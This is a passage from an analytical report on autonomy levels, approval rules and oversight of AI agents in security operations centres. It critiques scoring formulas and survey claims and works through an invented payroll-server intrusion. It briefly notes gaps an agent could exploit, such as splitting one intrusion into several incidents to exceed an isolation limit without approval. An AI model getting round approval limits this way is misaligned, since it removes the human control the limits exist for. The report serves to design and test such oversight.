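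Trust has the opposite problem. When the two weights add up to 1, the first bracket can't exceed 1, so A can never be lower than T. A trust score of 0.9 therefore puts the agent at Level 4 for every task in the SOC, however dangerous. Suppose an agent can shut down a hospital's patient records system. The complexity is 0.6, the risk is 1 (the highest possible value), and the analysts trust the agent at 0.9. The first bracket is 0.8 and the second is 0.1, so A is 0.92, or Level 4.

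The framework's own examples have this problem. Mohsin and colleagues give the investigation of a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet, an A between 0.1 and 0.3. If complexity and risk are both 0.9, the formula gives a value in that range only when trust is about 0.2 or less. With trust at 0.5, A is 0.55 and the investigation moves to Level 2.

The framework allows both weights to be 1, in which case the result can fall outside the scale. For example, if complexity and risk are 1 and trust is 0, A is −1 and human involvement is 2, twice the value for full human control.

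The table assigns no level to values between 0.6 and 0.7 or between 0.8 and 0.9, although these values are possible. It is also vague about values between 0 and 0.2 and places 0.4 in two levels. The ranges are approximate, so a SOC could round, but rounding 0.65 up instead of down would let the software take critical actions without a person's approval.

It's also unclear whether R measures the risk of the attack or the risk of the agent's action. Suppose ransomware is spreading and an agent wants to isolate an infected laptop. The attack is extremely dangerous, but isolating one laptop is not. With complexity at 0.4 and trust at 0.5, a SOC that scores the attack at 1 gets A = 0.65, while a SOC that scores the isolation at 0.1 gets A = 0.875. Neither value corresponds to a level. More worrying, scoring the attack gives the agent less freedom when waiting does the most harm. The SOC should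 score the risk of the action and compare it with the risk of delay, which the formula omits.

The formula also has no term for workload, and it reduces autonomy as tasks become more complex. Yet Mohsin and colleagues write that their framework can shift more autonomy to the AI as analysts get busier or incidents grow more sophisticated.

Finally, the trust score can rise without any improvement in the agent's decisions. For example, suppose an agent's past performance and uncertainty are both 0.5, and its task has complexity and risk of 0.8. If the three trust weights are equal and the agent's explanation score is 0.4, then T is about 0.47 and A is 0.57, which is Level 2. Raising the explanation score to 1 raises T to 0.67 and A to 0.73, which is Level 3, so the agent now acts alone because it writes better explanations. Good explanations help analysts catch mistakes, but at Level 3 analysts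 mostly don't check before the agent acts.

### Repairing the formula

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Requiring the two weights to add up to 1 would keep A between 0 and 1, and ranges that meet without overlapping would give every value exactly one level. The more serious problem is that a good score on one input can make up for a terrible score on another. Shuja avoids this by letting the lowest dimension decide the level, and a SOC could do the same by setting A to the lowest of T, 1 − C and 1 − R.

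| Task and software | C | R | T | A in the original formula | A with the lowest-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and safe, no trust | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Easy and safe, high trust | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| Highest risk, high trust | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Hardest and riskiest, no trust | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, or −1 with both weights at 1 | 0 |

The repaired version would require entirely manual work on the riskiest tasks, even though software that only gathers evidence or suggests an action could still help there. A SOC might therefore allow Level 1 for any task and use the calculation only to decide on higher levels.

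Even a repaired formula needs scores, and Mohsin and colleagues don't explain how to decide whether a task's complexity is 0.4 or 0.6. A difference of that size can change the level. A SOC that wants to use any such formula could have five analysts separately score the same 20 types of task. If their scores lead to different levels for half of the tasks, the formula is only expressing their disagreement in precise numbers. Discussing the scores may still be worthwhile, since the analysts would have to explain why one considers a task dangerous and another does not.

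### Counting what the software resolved

Shuja's autonomous action rate uses counts of past incidents instead of scores. It is the share of all incidents the system takes in that the AI resolves without a person. To meet that standard, the AI has to detect the incident, investigate, decide, respond and document the case, and nobody may approve or change anything along the way.

| Level on Shuja's scale | Proposed autonomous action rate |
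|---|---|
| L0 and L1 | 0% |
| L2 | 0–10% |
| L3 | 20–50% |
| L4 | 70–90% |
| L5 | 99–100% |

Shuja calls these bands proposals, based on his own operational experience and available industry data, and wants others to test them. The bands have gaps, so a rate of 15% or 60% has no level. His targets for L4 are also hard to reconcile. The AI should pass fewer than 10% of incidents to a person, but at a rate of 70%, people take part in 30%. People would therefore have to step in without the AI asking them to in more than 20% of incidents.

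The rate depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts. Its AI closes 700 as harmless and contains 15 of the other 300 without help, and analysts handle the remaining 285. If every alert counts, the AI has resolved 71.5% (715 of 1,000), which is in the L4 band. If only the 300 count, it has resolved 5% (15 of 300), which is in the L2 band.

Shuja probably intends the narrower count. He expects an L2 system to filter out 50–80% of the noise, and if each filtered alert counted as a resolved incident, the system's rate would be far above the 10% limit for L2. But he doesn't specify this in his definition, and a vendor has a reason to prefer the larger number. His other three dimensions limit the effect of an inflated rate, because a SOC with a rate of 71.5% and weak governance would still get a low level, but they don't help a buyer who sees only the rate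 in an advertisement.

A rate that counts every alert can also move in the wrong direction. If the same SOC improves its detection rules so that 600 of the harmless alerts never appear, the AI closes 100 harmless alerts and contains 15 real incidents out of 400 alerts. Its rate falls from 71.5% to about 29%, and the SOC drops from the L4 band to the L3 band even though its detection has improved. If instead a faulty rule produces 500 more harmless alerts and the AI closes them all, the rate rises to 81%.

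In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 70% of respondents reported the number of incidents handled, which has been the most common SOC metric for ten years. The survey report objects that this number measures how busy a SOC is, and that a rising count could mean either a better SOC or more attacks. The autonomous action rate is a fraction of the same count, so it has the same ambiguity.

#### Wrong answers count as resolved

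A wrongly closed alert raises the rate as much as a correctly closed one. If one of the 700 closures was a real attack, the rate is still 71.5%, at least until somebody notices and reopens the case. The rate is useful only alongside an error rate, and measuring that requires people to check some of the closures.

Checking a sample of closures can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 of the 700 closures and finds no mistakes. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, or 21 wrong closures among the 700. If exactly one of the 700 was a real attack, the analyst had only a one-in-seven chance of picking it. Planting attacks is a more efficient way to find mistakes. If a tester sends in 50 realistic attacks and the AI closes four of them, the SOC has found failures that months of random checks might have missed, although the test covers only the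 kinds of attack the tester thought of.

The rate also treats all incidents alike. An AI that blocks 15 known malicious addresses and one that shuts down 15 servers have both resolved 15 incidents. A few separate numbers would be more informative, such as 700 alerts closed as harmless with one confirmed mistake in a sample of 100, and 15 laptops isolated with two reversed. A manager could then see which kinds of work the AI does alone and how often it gets each one wrong. These figures don't add up to a level, but a manager would use them to choose one for each kind of action.

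### Where SOCs say they stand

Most evidence about how autonomous SOCs are today comes from surveys that security companies commission or publish. The most striking result is from *The Dream Is Real*, a survey of 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals by the analyst firm Omdia, published by Splunk. On the report's download page, 56% "expect" a fully autonomous SOC within the next three years. In an article on the same survey, Splunk writes that 56% of organizations "believe they can achieve" one in that time. Someone may believe a SOC could become fully autonomous but not expect it to, because of cost, regulation or caution.

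Neither wording describes the present, since Splunk also reports that 84% call their current approach AI-assisted or AI-augmented rather than fully autonomous. "Fully autonomous" is open to interpretation, because Splunk's own vision of an autonomous SOC includes human oversight. Some of the 56% may be picturing a SOC with no people, and others one like Shuja's L4.

Estimates of current use vary widely. Splunk reports that 65% of organizations already use agentic AI in security operations. *The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026) reports a Google-commissioned Omdia survey of 300 security practitioners and SOC managers in North America, in which 31% were using agentic AI in production and another 23% had definite plans to deploy it within one to two years. Use was more common in SOC teams of more than 25 people (37%) than in smaller ones (24%). Splunk's figure may be higher because its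 sample was different, or because it includes pilots and casual use, which "in production" excludes.

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* cites a survey in which 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organizations were piloting or already using AI agents to detect and respond to threats. Another 46% planned to start the following year. The download page, which Dropzone AI sponsors, doesn't give the number of respondents. A year later, Gartner put the market's use of AI SOC agents at 1% to 5%. Vendors could quote either figure, and both could be right if most of the 42% were only piloting agents or if the survey defined agents more broadly.

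#### A survey with levels

SentinelOne's *The Path to the Autonomous SOC* comes closest to asking SOCs for their level. The company commissioned 451 Research to survey 611 security decision-makers and practitioners in North America, and 96% of the organizations were using AI at the two earliest maturity levels. But these levels differ from those in SentinelOne's own maturity model, where Level 1 means fixed rules and playbooks. The survey's levels compare the AI to a job. Level 1 covers basic monitoring, like the work of a triage analyst, and Level 2 resembles a more senior triage analyst or a basic incident responder.

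Calling an AI a junior analyst doesn't specify what it may do alone. Some junior analysts are allowed to isolate a laptop without asking, while others have to call a supervisor, and the same is presumably true of AI systems described as junior. The 96% figure therefore shows that most respondents consider their AI junior, but it can't be converted into a level on Shuja's or Zeltser's scale.

#### Recommending and acting

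The headline figures from these surveys don't separate SOCs where AI recommends an action from SOCs where it carries one out. DeMattia and Gruber asked about using agentic AI "to augment or execute" security processes, so an organization whose agent only writes summaries could give the same answer as one whose agent disables accounts. Asked which tasks suited AI agents best, 29% of respondents chose automated incident response and 22% chose sorting and prioritizing alerts. It is slightly surprising that incident response ranked higher, since a response can do visible damage, but "automated" could include a response that waits for approval.

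Survey answers about trust are no easier to convert into a level. BetaNews' *AI-powered threats highlight the need for a unified approach to SOCs* reports another Splunk survey, from 2025, in which 11% of respondents trusted AI completely for mission-critical tasks. Splunk also reports that 61% trusted it somewhat. Mohsin and colleagues' formula would need these answers as numbers, and "somewhat" could reasonably be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

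Managers have similar reservations. Oxford Economics surveyed 650 chief information security officers for Splunk in July and August 2025, and Channel Dive reports that a lack of human oversight was their second-greatest concern about AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand describes the officers as moving toward AI but cautious about letting it make decisions alone.

Satisfaction is much higher than trust. In Rapid7's *AI is Working in the SOC* (2026), a survey of 500 security professionals that the company commissioned from Omdia, 97% reported seeing positive outcomes from AI. Rapid7 calls the findings "an independent benchmark", but they record opinions, not how well any system performed. In DeMattia and Gruber's survey, 96% of the 94 respondents who had adopted agentic AI reported a moderate or significant positive impact. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way can't distinguish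 good deployments from mediocre ones. *Results Are in* (Gruber and Marsh, 2026), a separate Omdia study of 385 professionals, describes how organizations assess the value of agentic AI as "more informal at this point".

A better survey would ask about events, for example whether software isolated a machine or disabled an account in the past 30 days without a person's approval, how many times it did so, and how many of those actions were later reversed. It could ask the same about alerts that software closed and nobody read. Many SOCs could answer from their logs, and the answers would mean the same thing whichever scale a reader prefers.

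### Tests by somebody other than the vendor

According to Shuja, no independent test assigns a product a level. In April 2026 he wrote that the field had no comprehensive, vendor-neutral benchmark covering an incident from beginning to end. Existing benchmarks test narrow tasks, and he cites a set that CrowdStrike and Meta published in September 2025 as an example. His own definition of L3 requires independent measurement.

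For now, people assign levels by reading product descriptions. *The Long Road to Automating the SOC* (Vickery, 2025), written for the investment firm Activant Capital, sorts products on a scale modeled on the levels of driving automation. It puts the assistant from Tines at Level 1, and Dropzone AI and D3's Morpheus at Level 2. Shuja also puts Dropzone AI and D3 at L2, but this is weak confirmation because the two scales are similar and neither man tested the products. Activant owns a stake in Tines. Vickery did not give Tines a high level, but he does insist that Level 1 tools are valuable.

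Vickery also argues that an AI that examines every alert with 80–90% accuracy would be a great improvement on SOCs that ignore up to 67% of their alerts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks. A SOC that reads a third of the alerts at random would miss six or seven attacks. An AI that is right 85% of the time about both real and harmless alerts would miss one or two, but it would also flag about 150 harmless alerts. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when attacks are this rare, so Vickery's argument holds only if the 80–90% applies to the attacks themselves. A tester would have to report the rates of missed attacks and false alarms separately.

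#### What a tester could establish

Some parts of a level are easy to test. A tester can set up an agent that needs approval to disable accounts, send it a convincing attack and see whether it waits for approval. The tester can also leave a request unanswered, cut the agent's connection to a security product, or try to trigger an eleventh isolation when the limit is ten. These tests have clear results and don't require judging whether the agent is clever.

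Measuring accuracy takes many more cases. To show with 95% confidence that an agent wrongly isolates fewer than 1% of the machines it examines, a tester needs about 300 harmless cases with no mistakes. The tester would also need a separate set of attacks to measure how many the agent misses, and the vendor must not have seen either set in advance.

Shuja's L4 also requires the agent's confidence to match its accuracy. A tester could check this by collecting 200 decisions for which the agent reported 95% confidence. About 10 should be wrong. If 30 are wrong, the agent is overconfident, and any rule that lets it act when its confidence is high will allow three times as many mistakes as the SOC expected. The tester would then need to repeat the test with attacks designed to make the agent highly confident in a wrong answer, because a real intruder would try the same thing.

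Even a thorough test would apply to only one version of a product with one set of permissions. A laboratory could certify that a product can work at a certain level, but not that a customer's SOC operates at that level. The SOC would therefore have to repeat at least the short tests that check whether the agent still stops and asks when it should, and do so itself after each change to the agent's settings or underlying model.

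## Who holds authority at each level in one incident

A tester can show that an agent requests approval before it isolates a machine, but not whether anyone will be awake to reply or whether that person has the authority to decide. The incident below, including the company and its staff, is invented to make these questions easier to answer.

### A stolen password at 2:10 a.m.

At 2:10 a.m. on payday, an AI SOC agent detects someone using a payroll clerk's stolen password on her laptop. A minute later, the same account logs in to the payroll server, which holds the bank details of 3,000 employees and must send their wages at 6:00 a.m. The clerk is asleep. One analyst is on shift, the incident response lead is on call at home, and the SOC manager is off duty.

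The agent could take three actions:

- It could isolate the laptop. This costs little, because nobody needs the laptop before morning, but it stops the intruder only if the intruder is working through that machine.
- It could disable the account, which blocks new logins from anywhere. The clerk could not work until someone restored it, and an open session might survive.
- It could isolate the payroll server. This protects the bank details but may delay everyone's wages.

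An administrator could reverse any of the three within minutes, but could not reverse a missed payday or the theft of the bank details.

### Six questions for four frameworks

The same six questions apply to every framework: who may permit the action, who can stop or undo it, who must be reached and how fast, what happens if nobody responds, who is accountable for a mistake, and when the permission ends. The first question needs a separate answer for each of the three actions.

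Three of the frameworks have a Level 3: SentinelOne's maturity model, Shuja's SIRP scale, and the scale by Mohsin and colleagues. The fourth is Zeltser's matrix, represented here by its endpoint isolation row, a sample with invented values. In that row, the agent can search without approval (Read L4) but needs a person's approval to isolate machines (Write L2). The row also sets conditions for a later promotion to L3. In the table, "silent" means the framework doesn't address the question.

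| Question | SentinelOne, Level 3 | Shuja, L3 | Mohsin and colleagues, Level 3 | Zeltser's endpoint isolation row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may permit isolating the laptop? | Probably an analyst | Nobody needs to if the SOC has classed it as low-risk; otherwise a person | Nobody needs to | An analyst |
| Who may permit disabling the account? | An analyst; the agent may only force a new login | Same as for the laptop | Silent | Outside the row |
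| Who may permit isolating the server? | An analyst | A person | An analyst, if the case counts as critical | The incident response lead |
| Who can stop or undo the action? | Silent | Silent | Analysts, through override controls | The help desk can release a machine |
| Who must be reached, and how fast? | The machine's owner, by ticket; no time limit | Whoever approves high-impact actions; no time limit | An analyst, for uncertain or critical cases; no time limit | The approver first, and the on-call lead at every isolation; no time limit |
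| What happens if nobody answers? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Silent | Silent | Silent | The SOC manager, or the incident response lead after hours |
| When does the permission end? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Searching without approval ends on the row's expiry date; isolating with approval continues |

Some of these gaps are reasonable, because a vendor that writes for thousands of customers cannot know who is on call at each of them. But a SOC that adopts one of these levels has to fill in the gaps itself, and the level number does not indicate that it needs to.

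### Three versions of Level 3

At SentinelOne's Level 3, the agent would force the clerk's account to log in again and open a ticket for the laptop's owner, who is asleep. The forced login would shut out an intruder who had hijacked an open session, but one who knows the password could log straight back in unless the company also requires a second proof of identity. Revoking stolen credentials belongs to Level 4, so disabling the account would wait for an analyst. Isolating the laptop would probably wait too, but this is less clear because people keep decisions about "broader incident containment", and a single laptop may not count as broad.

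On Shuja's scale, who holds authority over the laptop depends on a list of low-risk actions that the SOC has to write, because L3 requires defined boundaries for the agent's actions but does not specify which actions are low-risk. Two companies could both be at L3, but only one would have the laptop offline at 2:11. The server case looks clearer, since a high-impact action needs a person's approval. Under the looser rules of Shuja's own product, however, an agent with high confidence could isolate the payroll server before notifying the analyst.

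Mohsin and colleagues say a Level 3 agent isolates compromised machines by itself, so the laptop would go offline in seconds. But they also limit Level 3 agents to running response playbooks for low-risk incidents, and send ambiguous or critical cases to a person. The incident might pass as low-risk at 2:10, but not at 2:11, when the intruder is on the payroll server. The agent could therefore lose its authority to isolate the laptop within a minute, just as isolation became more urgent. At their Level 2, software also waits for confirmation before it isolates critical servers or privileged accounts. The Level 3 description does not repeat this condition, so it is unclear whether it still applies.

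In the port exercises that tested Mohsin and colleagues' framework, the assistant isolated the controllers of a driverless train and then suggested a wider inspection, but it still needed approval to restart a service. They attribute its freedom to act in later phases to "specific rules of engagement", which they do not reproduce. A SOC copying this arrangement would need those rules more than the autonomy level.

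Three vendors using these scales could therefore mean different things by "Level 3": an agent that opens a ticket, one that follows the buyer's own list, or one that takes the laptop offline by itself.

### In the loop by label, on the loop by description

The Level 3 heading in Mohsin and colleagues' framework includes "Human-in-the-Loop", but the description under it calls the arrangement human-on-the-loop. Analysts review the agent's work periodically and step in when the agent flags something uncertain or new. The later section on human involvement also describes Level 3 as human-on-the-loop, and their formula is consistent with that, giving people a share of only 0.2 to 0.3.

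At Level 2, the software waits for an analyst to approve critical actions, which is the usual meaning of "in the loop", but the section on human involvement lists this level as "on the loop".

In the payroll incident, the label affects planning before anyone opens an alert. A manager who plans from the label expects the agent to ask first and makes sure an approver is awake, while one who plans from the description may decide that a review at eight in the morning is enough. The second manager has read the framework correctly, but an auditor who checks only for the words "human in the loop" would see no difference between the two plans. A contract or policy should therefore state the rule itself, such as "the agent may not isolate a server until the incident response lead approves".

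Mohsin and colleagues also don't settle who answers for the agent. Their paper follows the US standards institute NIST in dividing security work into functions, one of which is governance, but a footnote puts the governance of people working with AI outside the paper's scope. They describe a top tier of SOC staff who oversee policy, risk and compliance. These staff work out of the loop and check the agent's reports afterwards, so the people who come closest to being accountable would have no part in the decision at 2:11.

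### A row that names a person

Zeltser's row works well for the first minute of the incident. The agent proposes isolating the laptop, and the analyst on shift approves. Isolating the server requires the incident response lead's approval, as would isolating more than five workstations. After hours, the lead is also accountable for the agent's actions. The sample lists only roles, but Zeltser wants a real row to include the person's name too.

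Three months of accurate isolations would justify promoting the agent. It could then isolate the laptop by itself if the detection was high-confidence and the incident involved no more than five workstations. Isolating the server would still require the lead's approval. The five-workstation limit is more useful than a general statement that the agent handles low-risk cases, because software can enforce it. But the agent may also group alerts into incidents. If it treated one intruder's work as four separate incidents, it could isolate 20 workstations without approval. A company-wide hourly limit would close that gap.

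The row does not cover disabling the account. Zeltser classes that action as a Write, like host isolation, but the row's Write permission covers only isolating machines. If the SOC's software permissions match the row exactly, the agent cannot disable the account even with approval, and the intruder can keep using the password from another computer. The company would need to add the action to the row or write a second row.

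The help desk can release an isolated machine in minutes, which is a sensible safeguard against mistakes, but an intruder could also call and ask for the release. A caller who has the clerk's password may know enough about her to persuade the help desk that the isolation was an error. The row does not require the help desk to check with the analyst or the lead first, but it should during an open incident.

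The row also has no rule for when the incident response lead fails to reply. The software alerts the lead at every isolation, but there is no deadline or second contact. Because isolation is at L2, the command waits and the intruder stays on the payroll server. Zeltser separately advises SOCs to name someone to cover for an absent approver, which helps, though the substitute may also fail to reply.

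The SOC could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the row. It would send the request to the SOC manager after five minutes and state whether, after ten, the agent isolates the server or leaves it running. Either choice is defensible, since isolating the server could delay wages and leaving it running could expose the bank details of 3,000 people. The head of finance should help make this choice in advance, because the lead understands intruders but may not know that wages go out at six.

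### What a level forces people to decide

Levels help with some of this. On Shuja's scale, the company cannot properly claim L3 until somebody has written down what the agent may do alone. Writing it down moves the argument about the laptop from the middle of the night to a meeting, where the people who know about payroll can take part. Buyers can also use a level to ask any vendor which actions its product takes at that level without approval.

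Reavis would use the level to decide who has to agree before a company deploys an agent. He suggests the business owner for Level 1, a manager and the security team for Level 2, a formal review board for Level 3, and an executive for Level 4. He calls this "a natural forcing function", because anyone who wants more autonomy for an agent has to persuade more senior people. He would also have a Level 1 system reviewed about once a year and a Level 4 system perhaps every week. Under his scheme, the payroll company could at least show a record of the meeting that approved its agent to act alone.

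In his general framework, Reavis leaves open whether an agent that normally works at Level 3 should drop to Level 1 during a security incident. This is a good precaution for an agent that pays invoices. But a SOC agent that responds to intrusions has nothing to do until there is an incident, so the rule would take away its freedom to isolate the laptop just when it found the intruder.

The approval that Reavis describes also happens months before the incident. At 2:11 the company needs to know who can approve at that moment, and "a person approves" could refer to any of four people. The analyst is awake but may have no right to stop the wages. The incident response lead may have that right but is at home. The SOC manager answers for the agent during the day. The head of finance is responsible for payroll but is not on any call list. A level describes how the machine behaves toward "a human"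 but doesn't specify which human, and companies often fail to work that out themselves.

### Defaults that a vendor sets

A company may also have given software permission to act without ever discussing the decision. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security suite, uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, to identify and contain attacks in progress. According to Microsoft, as of June 2026 it can disable a compromised account and cut off a suspicious device. A preview version also isolates a compromised machine from the network for a limited time. For critical machines it uses narrower blocks meant to stop an attack from spreading without halting work.

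Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) reported that the feature was on by default. Customers can exempt particular users, device groups or internet addresses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, and to turn the whole feature off, customers have to open a support case and explain why. If the payroll company used Defender and never changed these settings, the software might disable the clerk's account at 2:11. Nobody at the company would have approved that action that night, and possibly nobody there had ever decided to allow the software to take it.

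The settings are also easy to misread. Customers choose an automation level for each group of devices, and the strictest level that still investigates alerts is labeled "Semi - require approval for all folders". Microsoft describes this level as requiring approval for all remediation actions, but notes in its configuration instructions that it still allows attack disruption to act without manual approval. An administrator who chose it so that a person would approve everything could still find the laptop cut off. Preventing that requires choosing "no automated response", which also switches off automated investigation for those devices.

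Microsoft lists eight administrator roles that can configure attack disruption, from Global Administrator to Helpdesk Administrator, although exempting a user or device requires a Security Administrator or higher. These roles determine who can change the settings, but not who should answer for them. Other software may also hold some authority. Microsoft warns that a customer's own script for keeping employees' accounts active could re-enable a disabled account during an attack. In the payroll incident, such a script could let the intruder back in at 2:30 without anyone deciding to allow it.

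There is a good case for acting by default. Many companies have nobody awake at that hour, and wrongly isolating one laptop does little harm compared with ransomware. Microsoft says that a customer's security team can undo every automatic action. It also says that it first tests new detectors without letting them act, then releases them gradually, and that it keeps the precision of containment at 99% or higher. By Microsoft's own figure, then, at most one containment in 100 hits something harmless.

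Even if the figure is accurate, it affects how a SOC writes its rules. Under Zeltser's row, a SOC holds the agent at L2 after two false isolations in a quarter. A large company with 200 isolations in a quarter should expect up to two false ones at 99% precision, so it might demote software that was working as advertised. A company with two false isolations out of ten has 80% precision and good reason to worry. A SOC should therefore set this trigger as a share of isolations as well as a count.

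Defaults can also change. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, Defender for Business used full automation on all devices by default, and new default settings were rolling out. Customers who had set their own levels for groups of devices kept them, while those who had not would get the new defaults.

Zeltser advises SOCs to include vendors' AI in the matrix and to check regularly that the software's settings match the recorded levels. If a company's matrix requires approval for isolation but its security suite is set to isolate machines automatically, the suite will isolate them without approval.

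### When a managed provider holds the settings

Many companies pay an outside provider to watch their systems and respond to attacks, a service called managed detection and response (MDR). The security company Sophos sells this service, and its *MDR threat response* describes three modes that determine what its team may do. The modes govern people, not an AI agent, but they address the question that all four frameworks leave unanswered.

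| Sophos mode | What the team does in the payroll incident | If no contact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notify Only | Investigates to a limited extent and notifies the customer | Takes no action |
| Collaborate | Investigates, recommends actions and waits for written permission | Waits, unless the customer has ticked a box that lets the team act |
| Authorize | Contains the attack, then tells the customer | Has already acted |

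The box under Collaborate takes effect only after the team has tried to reach every listed contact by phone. By ticking it or leaving it blank, whoever controls the settings decides in advance what the team may do if nobody answers. An AI agent could have the same option, with a time limit and a separate choice for each kind of machine. A single mode for the whole company would not suit the payroll incident, where the laptop and the server call for different decisions.

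A customer that buys the service directly can make these choices. According to Sophos' *MDR setup*, the service prompts new customers for their settings when they first sign in, and they must name at least one contact before they can use it.

When a partner company manages the service for many customers, its choices apply by default to all its existing and new customers, according to Sophos' *MDR settings*. The partner can also list its own administrators as the contacts, so the call at 2:11 might go to someone who doesn't know about the payroll run. Customers on some licenses must have a local administrator as the main contact. If the partner overrides a customer's contacts or resets them to the partner's defaults, the customer can no longer edit the settings in its own account.

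A small company may be better off this way, since it hired the partner because it has no night staff, and the partner is more likely to pick up the phone. But the partner's default may be Authorize for both a dental practice and a payroll company, and if wages go out late, employees will complain to their employer. The company should ask the partner for its mode and contact list in writing, and for notice before either changes.

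### How much of this a policy covers

Companies often have no written rule to consult. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, Bromiley (2026) reports that 41% of organizations use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, 39% use it informally without a policy, and 13% would like to start using it. The 536 respondents were security and IT professionals whose organizations were already using AI or planning to.

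These figures are only indirect evidence about response agents. The most common tasks were analyzing logs, explaining threats and writing code, so a company with no policy may have analysts who paste logs into a chatbot rather than an agent that isolates servers. The sample also excludes organizations with no interest in AI. SANS lists 14 sponsors, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. Still, an organization without a policy for chatbots is unlikely to have a careful one for agents.

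Two other results from the same survey are more relevant to the payroll incident. Of the organizations surveyed, 69% assessed the AI risks of outside suppliers, but 47% of that group also trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier. Bromiley concludes that many of these assessments must be form-filling exercises. Such an assessment would probably not reveal which actions a product takes by default.

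Half of the security leaders surveyed reported a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners who answered an identically worded question. Only 57 leaders took part, and they did not necessarily work for the same organizations as the practitioners, so the gap may be smaller or larger than it looks. But a program will not help at 2:11 if the night analyst has never heard of it. A SOC manager can check what the analyst knows at the next shift handover by asking who may isolate the payroll server, whom to call first, and what to do if that person does not pick up.
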